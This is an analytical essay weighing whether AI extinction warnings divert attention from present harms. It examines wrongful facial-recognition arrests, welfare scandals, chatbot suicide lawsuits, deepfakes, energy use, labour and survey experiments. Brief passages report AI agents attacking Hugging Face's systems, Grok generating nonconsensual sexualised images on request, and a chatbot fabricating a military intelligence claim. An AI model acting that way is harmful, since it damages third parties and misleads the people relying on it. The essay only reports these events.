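Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, were more concerned with step 2. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. They reviewed 167 papers about the risks of these models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, according to whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. They contrasted this literature with two government initiatives of 2023, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the Group of Seven's Hiroshima process. They thought both initiatives had concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes, and they called the difference from the literature a "visibility gap".

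The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of harms. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the team analysed the papers systematically but not the agendas. A gap between the research and the agendas at one moment also doesn't show that attention moved away from these harms. To show that, the team would have needed to find that similar meetings gave more time to discrimination or working conditions before the extinction warnings began. The team also gave another reason why some harms go unnoticed, which is that damage from mining or badly paid data-labelling work happens far down a supply chain and may take years to come to light.

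### Convenience and cause

Many people who make this argument move between a weak version, that the warnings are convenient for AI companies, and a strong one, that they cause people to neglect present harms. The headline of Lennard's (2026) column for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the strong claim, but her main argument is the weak one. She wrote that, whatever the executives believe, such warnings are "highly convenient" for anyone who would rather not deal with the damage AI is known to cause. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

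The weak version of the argument doesn't depend on steps 2 to 4, because an excuse can be convenient even if legislators pass the law anyway. Coxon's resignation and the attack by OpenAI's agents explain the timing of the warnings at least as well as a wish to change the subject does. Lennard herself noted that AI stocks had fallen during the week of warnings, which counts against the view that the warnings were a way to attract investors.

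Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies "has made the situation worse". Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, tried to show how this happened in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He compared AI companies with the cigarette companies that met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argued that AI executives use a new method, drawing attention to future threats so that present ones look small.

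Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. A few months later, according to him, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits his account, but it would fit equally well if she had wanted a weaker law for economic reasons and the extinction warnings had made no difference.

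In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered each effect that critics attribute to extinction talk. They asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing, but ChatGPT could have caused both. They judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported", while accepting that some distraction could occur. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he too has a side in this dispute.

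Whether anyone intends the diversion is a separate question. Richards and colleagues thought most of the researchers raising the alarm were sincere and had not considered the side effects. If that is right, the strong version of the argument could be true without any dishonesty. Proof that Coxon was sincere, or that an executive was cynical, would not settle whether it is true.

### Four channels

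Talk of extinction could divert attention from present harms in one part of public life but not in another. For example, newspapers might neglect these harms while parliaments continue to legislate on them. The argument therefore needs separate evidence for each of four channels.

| Channel | What would support the diversion claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who have just read extinction warnings worry less about bias or job losses than similar people who have not | They worry just as much, or more |
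| Press coverage | When extinction is in the news, reporters publish fewer stories on present harms than the earlier trend predicts | Stories on present harms keep to the trend or exceed it |
| Law-making | Legislators drop, delay or weaken bills on present harms to make room for extinction | The same legislators keep passing such bills, or pass both kinds |
| Money and expertise | Funders cut grants for work on present harms, or researchers leave it, in favour of extinction | The new money and people come from elsewhere, and work on present harms continues to grow |

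Public concern is the easiest of the four channels to test, because researchers can show different headlines to randomly chosen groups, as a team at the University of Zurich has done. Researchers have no comparable control group for the other three.

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) directed the complaint at the press. He called its "obsession with software-powered doomsday" a misdirection from a deadlier problem, that public interest regulators no longer function. His concern is the neglect of regulation in general, which a count of stories about deepfakes or biased algorithms could miss entirely.

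In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argued that technology companies support work on the safety of their models "nearly always as an alternative to government legislation", and that the bodies they set up attract bright people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules. But he also counted university ethics centres among the distractions. His objection was to voluntary work that replaces law, and a company could use research on present harms for the same purpose.

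The meaning of *safety* may matter within research. The word could cover bias, misinformation, and damage to privacy or the environment. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticises researchers and organisations that tie it to long-term catastrophe and so push those subjects to the edge of the field. This may do little harm if the same work continues under the name "AI ethics", but it becomes harmful if governments and donors use the narrower meaning when they award posts and grants for "safety".

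### The share can fall while the amount rises

Even with good data, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI in one month, 70 of them on present harms. Then a researcher resigns with a warning about extinction, and the next month newspapers publish 160 stories, 80 of them on present harms. A critic can report diversion because the share of stories on present harms has fallen from 70% to 50%, while a defender can report that present harms are getting more coverage because the number of stories has risen from 70 to 80.

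Whether to measure attention to present harms by its share or its total amount depends on where the attention comes from. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hours, so a smaller share means less time for those harms. A deepfake victim who wants a reporter to take an interest has more reason to care about the number of stories on such harms than about their share of coverage.

Step 4 is about what would have happened without the warning, which neither figure shows. If coverage of present harms would otherwise have reached 95 stories, the resignation reduced it by 15, but if coverage would have stayed at 70, the resignation added 10.

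### How stories about the future steer governance

Some critics argue that extinction warnings change which policies seem reasonable, even if politicians have time to address both extinction and present harms. The theory behind this comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who uses the term *sociotechnical imaginaries* for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions adopt and act on. Such a vision can become hard to abandon, which a study of AI policy in China, the United States, France and Germany called "lock-in". Once a government has invested in a future and promised it to voters, it needs the investment to pay off.

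*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the theory to the dispute over AI risk. It compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the danger of superintelligence, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological growth, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. It concludes that all three camps narrow the choices open to governments. Those who fear extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars come to see reform as futile.

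This is a plausible account of how diversion could work, but three texts cannot show that it happened, and Oldenburg and Papyshev did not trace any law back to them. Their charge that each camp treats the future of AI as settled fits their own examples badly, because the first text calls for an "off switch" and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev also credit research on present harms with helping to shape the EU's AI Act. If so, the critics' story has steered governance too, to some extent.

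Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, proposed a different mechanism, in which alarm about AI shifts blame away from the companies that make it. Sociologists speak of a *moral panic* when public outrage at a group far exceeds the harm it does. Luccioni and LaCroix argued that AI companies have inverted this pattern by spreading alarm about their own product. People then come to see "AI" as a single independent agent and lose sight of the companies behind it. Protesters who denounce AI in general can make this worse, but the audience at the People's AI Assembly booed the technology executives themselves.

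### Do worries about AI compete or reinforce each other?

The main reply to the diversion claim is that worrying about one danger from AI makes people more likely to worry about others. Someone who reads that AI agents have broken into a company's computers may find it easier to believe that an AI system wrongly rejected a job applicant. A government that hires experts to inspect AI for one reason can ask them to inspect it for another. Swoboda and colleagues argued that extinction talk strengthens the case for regulating AI now and would be a risky way for companies to avoid rules. Even Richards and colleagues accepted that such talk draws policymakers' attention to safety, although they feared it could backfire.

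Critics answer that there may be more regulation, but of the wrong kind. Some AI safety researchers have proposed licences for models that take more than a set amount of computing power to train. Such a law would probably not cover a facial recognition system that leads to wrongful arrests, because that takes far less computing power. Richards and colleagues gave an example of the two aims conflicting, in which limits on the open release of models might help to prevent a rogue AI but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Conversely, Swoboda and colleagues conceded that removing prejudice from training data may do nothing about extinction.

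The same problem can arise in testing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes *trajectory neglect*, in which assessments that focus on vivid catastrophes or single bad answers underestimate harm that builds up over long use. A chatbot could pass every such test and still damage someone who relies on it every day, and an inspector looking for signs of hacking or deception would have no reason to notice.

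The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, but that much of this work concerns technical qualities such as reliability and resistance to attack. Governments have done less about surveillance, discrimination and violence. This matches the critics' description, but the index does not attribute the pattern to extinction warnings, and ordinary worries about hackers and faulty software could also explain it.

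The complements reply therefore rebuts the claim that extinction talk must reduce regulation, but it doesn't show that the resulting rules help people whom AI is already harming. The critics' answer also has a gap, because a law on frontier models diverts effort only if legislators would otherwise have written a better law on something else. If they would have done nothing, the law leaves a person facing wrongful arrest no better or worse off.

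Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make a more fundamental objection in AlgorithmWatch's position paper. They accept that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory support each other, but not while one side uses a method that lets extinction override everything else. Their objection works against people who set priorities by counting endless future generations, but many people who fear extinction don't reason that way. Even without those generations, a 10% chance of extinction would outweigh most present harms in a simple count of expected deaths. A critic who rejects that result has to dispute the 10% or deny that such totals should decide priorities.

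### Does the dispute reduce to how likely extinction is?

Another reply is that whether warnings of extinction are a distraction depends on how likely extinction is. Some loss of attention to present harms may be justified if extinction within a decade is a serious possibility, but if the chance is negligible, attention to it is wasted even if it wasn't diverted from those harms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a related point about the Center for AI Safety's statement, arguing that a "global priority" should be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces.

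In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but receives little money because it is so unlikely. They also invoked Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same reasoning would justify almost anything. These are fair objections to someone who argues from a minute chance, but not to Hubinger, who puts the chance at 10%. A critic of Hubinger has to argue that his estimate is wrong.

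So the reply succeeds on whether a shift of attention would be bad, but it cannot settle whether the shift occurs. A person can fear extinction and still believe that companies exploit the fear. Techdirt reported that in 2023 Arvind Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. He has since withdrawn the claim that they were used this way.

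The probability of extinction is also a poor guide to how much good more attention would do. Another article about extinction might not make anyone safer, while an article about a faulty facial recognition system might persuade a police force to stop using it. And on a rights-based view, such as that of Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, someone the police wrongly arrest is owed a remedy however likely extinction is.

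## Which present harms do critics point to, and how good is the evidence?

Critics of the extinction warnings point to many harms that AI already causes, from false arrests to higher electricity bills. Court records and official inquiries document some of these harms in detail, while the evidence for others is a leaked document, a single investigation or a forecast. In several of the best-known cases, it is unclear how much of the damage AI caused.

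### Wrongful arrests

In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo police were investigating a series of bank frauds, and facial recognition software had linked Lipps to the suspect. Such software compares a picture with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026). She spent about six months in jail before authorities dropped the charges on Christmas Eve.

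Fargo's police chief at the time admitted in March 2026 that investigators had made errors and should not have used the tool. Lipps sued the city and a detective in September. She wants $10 million, but the city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The investigation clearly failed, but the city's liability has not been established. The false match may not explain all six months, because Lipps stayed in Tennessee until October while the authorities there dealt with a probation matter.

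In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, wrote in a ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in the city of Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for relying on facial recognition alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith let the case proceed but did not find that the allegation was true, and a judge who considers a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

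A false match can also mislead witnesses. The software searches for similar faces, so a false match tends to be an innocent person who resembles the suspect. If police then show a witness that person's photograph among pictures of people who look less like the suspect, the witness will probably choose it. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

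Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, says that police wrongly arrested him after using facial recognition software. A restaurant employee picked his photograph from a line-up, and police arrested him in 2024 on a charge of trying to lure a child in a city more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that police applied for a warrant without disclosing that the picture they had fed into the software was of low quality, or that a search of a licence plate database suggested Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county. The prosecutor later dropped the charges, but the claim that police concealed evidence is still an allegation.

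The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of June 2026. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) cites a Washington Post count of at least eight in January 2025. The true total is probably higher. The ACLU's June list of states with known cases did not include Kentucky, so it seems to have missed Osorio's case. Police rarely have to disclose that they used the software, and sometimes they barely know it themselves. In a Maryland investigation that put Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in jail for six months, the match came from someone on an email list for police and private investigators. The second and third police departments to receive the tip were told only that somebody had "recognized" her.

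Fifteen cases cannot show how often the technology fails. That would require knowing how many searches police run and how many lead to an arrest. The cases therefore cannot establish either the ACLU's statement that the technology "frequently gets it wrong" or the opposite claim that such errors are rare. They also do not show whether facial recognition leads to more false arrests than eyewitnesses do.

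The charge of racial bias has also become more complicated. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reported that nine of the ten victims known by August 2025 were Black. But several victims identified since then are white, including Dillon and Kimberlee Williams. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have found bias in most facial recognition algorithms, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Better algorithms might not remove the disparity, because it could also come from whose photographs are in police databases and whom officers most readily suspect.

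Defenders of the software can fairly blame these arrests on detectives who skipped basic checks. Police in New York arrested a man eight inches taller than the suspect, and police in Detroit arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant. But many departments already tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. Osorio's complaint says that Florence had such a policy, and if so, the policy was not enough to stop an officer from trusting the software.

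### Welfare debts in the Netherlands and Australia

Critics of AI often cite two welfare scandals that began before ChatGPT, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia. They hurt far more people than the known facial recognition errors, but AI was only part of the cause of the Dutch scandal and arguably played no part in the Australian one.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters and made them pay back large sums. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concluded that the cabinet, parliament, government agencies and courts had all failed these people. Officials punished small mistakes as fraud, and budget cuts gave them an incentive to look for more fraud. The report also found that the government's use of data to select people for checks had violated their rights to privacy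 and equal treatment.

By the end of 2025 the authorities had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Not every applicant was a victim. The government had paid more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 for each recognised victim, according to written answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. The payment figures imply at least 42,000 recognised victims.

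The AI in the scandal was a risk model that chose which applications officials should check. According to Amnesty International, the model adjusted itself with experience and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. A civil servant then had to review each flagged case by hand, with no information about why the model had flagged it.

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes how suspicion of fraud could lead to more suspicion. The tax authority kept a list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. When new information came in about someone on the list, risk models flagged it and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. Being on the list thus made further scrutiny, and so a wrong finding of fraud, more likely. People stayed on it for an average of 4.8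 years.

Much of the damage did not come from the algorithm. In one office, staff refused people personal payment plans because they misread a ticked box as proof of fraud, when it meant only that a case needed a closer look. The law mattered even more. It did not let officials reduce a penalty in proportion to the error, so a missing signature could cost a family tens of thousands of euros. Researchers at the University of Antwerp described the model as extremely accurate at finding mistakes. This is compatible with Amnesty's finding of discrimination, since a model can find real mistakes and still lead inspectors to check foreigners more often. A more lenient law would have made the same errors much less harmful, whereas a fairer model would have spread the ruinous penalties more evenly.

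Australia's Robodebt scheme, meant to recover overpaid benefits, used a simpler method that relied heavily on *income averaging*. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads the income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they claimed benefits. The system then bills them for benefits they were entitled to.

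*Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, estimated that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, then settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the averaged debts to zero. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reported that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

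Robodebt is strong evidence that automated decisions can harm people on a huge scale, but it is poor evidence about AI, because the error was a calculation that someone could have done on paper. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blamed people for failing to see what the machine could not do. Critics who call Robodebt an AI scandal use the term too loosely. They have a better case when they cite Robodebt as an example of the harm that results when a government automates decisions faster than it can correct them.

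### Suicide lawsuits

The most serious accusation against chatbots is that they have encouraged people to kill themselves. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the website Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and the settlement does not establish whether a chatbot caused his death.

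The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and their complaint quotes his conversations with it at length. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he used it. That month, other users and families filed seven more lawsuits against the company, four of them over suicides.

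Chat logs give these families better evidence than most relatives of people who die by suicide have, because they record the chatbot's replies and when it sent them. But the logs cannot show what a teenager would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them were surely in distress before they opened the chatbot, so the figure does not show how many people the chatbot harmed or helped.

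### Sexual deepfakes

Causation is much easier to establish for sexual deepfakes, because the false sexual image that an AI system makes of a real person is itself the injury. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. The sample is large enough to support the overall scale of the estimate. But the group did not look at the users' requests, so its total does not show how many of the images were of real people who had not consented.

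X restricted the feature in mid-January 2026, after an outcry from several governments. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened formal investigations into X that month. This harm is easier to attribute to an AI company than most on the critics' list, because the company built the tool, ran it and published what it made.

### War and surveillance

Armed forces keep most of their records secret, so the evidence about AI in war comes largely from journalists and their unnamed sources. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) collects the main allegations, including one about a US strike that killed scores of schoolgirls in Iran. Citing Bloomberg, the article reports that military staff fed intelligence into Maven, an AI tool made by Palantir, and chose targets in a few minutes instead of hours. The staff allegedly assumed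 that Maven would catch any errors, but it did not.

New York's Democratic Socialists went further in their guide for people testifying to the city council. They wrote that AI systems "run the US Kill Chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and that these systems had caused the school bombing (DSA Tech Action Working Group). Jacobin's account does not support this. In that account, people chose to use the tool and failed to check its work, which is closer to what happened in the facial recognition cases.

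Jacobin also blames AI for much of the destruction in Gaza. The best-known source for that claim is a 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, in which six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. The six officers' consistent accounts are significant evidence, but outsiders cannot check the numbers.

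Jacobin also cites a near miss. CNN reported that in the spring of 2026, an analyst in a US special operations command used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot invented the claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off for an operation to board it before officials discovered the error. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", and Jacobin argued that a war between the United States and China could threaten humanity's survival. The false report is a present harm, or at least a present failure, but the war is hypothetical. Jacobin criticises extinction warnings, but its argument here uses the same kind of reasoning, moving from a small incident to a catastrophe that has not happened.

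Campaigners in New York also object to the facial recognition and licence plate cameras that supply data to police and immigration officers. Agencies' use of these systems is easier to document than the number of people harmed by them. Surveillance can even help a suspect. In Dillon's complaint, the licence plate search was among the best evidence that police had the wrong man.

### Electricity and water

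Electricity demand from data centres rose 17% worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, quotes these figures from the International Energy Agency, along with its finding that demand from AI-focused data centres grew even faster.

The growth is fast, but it starts from a small base. The agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so growth of 17% adds about a quarter of a percentage point to world demand, roughly a twelfth of the total rise in 2025. AI accounts for only part of their electricity use, because data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments. The claim in the Democratic Socialists' guide that data centres are "destroying our climate" is therefore too strong for now, though it could become more accurate if growth continues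 at this rate.

Data centres can place a heavy burden on the places around them even if their effect on the world's electricity supply is slight. They used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. A household near a cluster of data centres may have to share the cost of new power lines. This is one reason campaigns against data centres have drawn in people with little interest in AI.

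Critics have overstated water use by a much larger margin. Karen Hao, who spoke at the People's AI Assembly, wrote in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google planned in Chile would use about a thousand times as much water as the population of the surrounding municipality. The blogger Andy Masley pointed out that this figure was at least a thousand times too high. Hao traced the mistake to a confusion of units and corrected it.

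The national figures are modest too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mainly for cooling, and about 12 times as much indirectly, through the power stations that supplied them. Together, these come to about 0.2% of the water that the United States takes from rivers, lakes and wells. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used about a quarter of a millilitre of water, but that figure excludes the water used by power stations and in training the model. As with electricity, the burden depends on the place. A data centre that takes drinking water from a dry district can cause a shortage there, even though the national percentage is small.

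### Low pay and lost jobs

AI companies depend on people, often in poorer countries, who label data and filter out disturbing material. The most influential evidence about their conditions is a Time magazine investigation from January 2023. It used pay slips, contracts and interviews to show that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI. Some of that text described child sexual abuse and murder in graphic detail.

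OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70 and that pay could reach $3.74 an hour. The documents are good evidence about this contract, which involved only a few dozen people. They don't show what a typical data worker earns, and many data workers today are well-paid specialists who correct models' answers in law or medicine.

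Estimates of job losses are less certain. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that regulators should concentrate on observable risks and lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as one of them. The number resembles a well-known 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of how many full-time jobs AI could in principle expose to automation, not how many had been lost. El Louadi thus treats a forecast as an observed harm, while criticising others for treating forecasts as facts.

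Studies of actual employment have produced conflicting results. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University examined records from the largest US payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied.

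Both findings could be right. Employers may stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone or cut pay, and Danish firms may have adopted the technology differently from American ones. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies could also explain some of the American decline. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do far more of a programmer's work on their own, so neither reliably shows what is happening now. A company's claim that AI caused its redundancies is weak evidence by itself, because investors may prefer that explanation to falling sales.

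### What a record of harm can and cannot settle

The best-documented of these cases differ from extinction risk in three ways. They have identifiable victims who can describe what happened to them and ask for a remedy. Their causes can be investigated, as the Dutch inquiry and Australia's Royal Commission did by questioning officials and reading their files. And existing law often applies. Robodebt's victims won a settlement without any new law on AI, and so did Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested. Under his settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up.

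These advantages are strongest for arrests, welfare debts and deepfakes. They are much weaker for job losses and the climate, where nobody can say which graduate would have been hired or which tonne of carbon dioxide came from a chatbot. Extinction risk can also be investigated to some extent. OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim and a sequence of events to reconstruct, although the damage was tiny compared with the disaster some people fear will follow.

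El Louadi's table of risks lists "None observed" for both superintelligence with the wrong goals and recursive self-improvement. He argues that after 60 years without either, people should become more sceptical that AI will soon cause a catastrophe.

The reply is that a record of past harm cannot settle how large a future one might be. The lack of a catastrophe should reassure people only to the extent that they expected one by now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction, and that even if it will, there was a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe so far because the systems were too weak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then lowers the 10% only to about 9.5%. If the same person had expected a 50% chance of catastrophe by now, the estimate would fall to about 5%. Most people who fear superintelligence expect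 the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet, so the lack of a catastrophe since 1965 should barely change their minds.

This reply gives no reason to believe the 10% figure, because a clean record is compatible with both a large danger and no danger. Lipps and Osorio can make their case without predicting anything, but people who warn of extinction still have to supply other evidence, such as tests of how current systems behave when they get the chance to deceive or escape.

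## Do people worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction?

People apparently worry no less, or only slightly less, about present harms after hearing about extinction. The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants. Headlines about extinction made people think an AI catastrophe was more plausible, but did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments tested only whether extinction talk lowers public concern, which is one of the four ways it could divert attention from present harms.

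### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. The samples were balanced by gender and political views but were not necessarily representative in other ways.

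Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across subjects.

Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so the second study asked separately about *likelihood* within ten years and *impact*, meaning how significant the harm would be if it occurred. The third study used all three measures.

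The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (first study) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

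Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some statistically significant results by chance, so they corrected for it. After the correction, only three of the eight changes in the table remained significant: both increases in concern about catastrophe, and the first study's increase in concern about present harms. The only significant change in concern about present harms was therefore an increase, which is what people who think worries about AI reinforce each other would expect.

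The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that favours the diversion claim. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, was below 0.01 before the correction and 0.051 after it, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the third study.

People also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, even after reading about extinction. The University of Zurich put this finding in the headline of its press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But this comparison doesn't test the diversion claim, because people who worry more about job losses than about extinction may still worry less about job losses than they did before. On average, people also thought that a catastrophe for humanity would have about as much impact as present harms, which suggests that some of them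 did not read the question as Hoes and Gilardi meant it.

### Could the experiments have missed a small decrease?

An estimate and its p-value imply a margin of error, which shows roughly how large an effect the experiments could have missed. The third study's result for the impact of present harms is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. For likelihood, the range is from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.3. The study therefore makes a large decrease very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

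Even a fall of 0.2 points matters, because the headlines also had little effect on fears of catastrophe, raising the rating of AI's capability to cause one by only 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. If the rating for present harms had also dropped by 0.1 points, each point of added worry about extinction would have displaced about a third of a point of worry about present harms, and the third study could not have distinguished that drop from no change.

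The second and third studies also differ on impact by more than chance would usually produce. Averaging them gives a fall of about 0.15 points, with a range from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.06. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. Either difference might explain the disagreement. The evidence against a decrease is stronger for capability, where ratings rose on the five-point scale in both studies that measured it.

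The title's "do not distract" is therefore too firm. The article itself reports only a lack of "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, and in the press release Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dropped these qualifications and cited the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post did make a fair point that Hoes is unlikely to have designed the experiments to vindicate people who fear extinction, since she had announced her results on social media with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom".

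### Five headlines in one sitting

Because the groups differed only in what they read, Hoes and Gilardi can attribute differences between them to the headlines. But they measured opinions in a single session, and reading five headlines is not much like following the news in September 2026, when extinction was covered for weeks. Repeated warnings might reduce concern about other harms, or they might make people more suspicious of everything AI companies do. The study also took place after the open letters of 2023, so even the control group had probably heard such warnings before.

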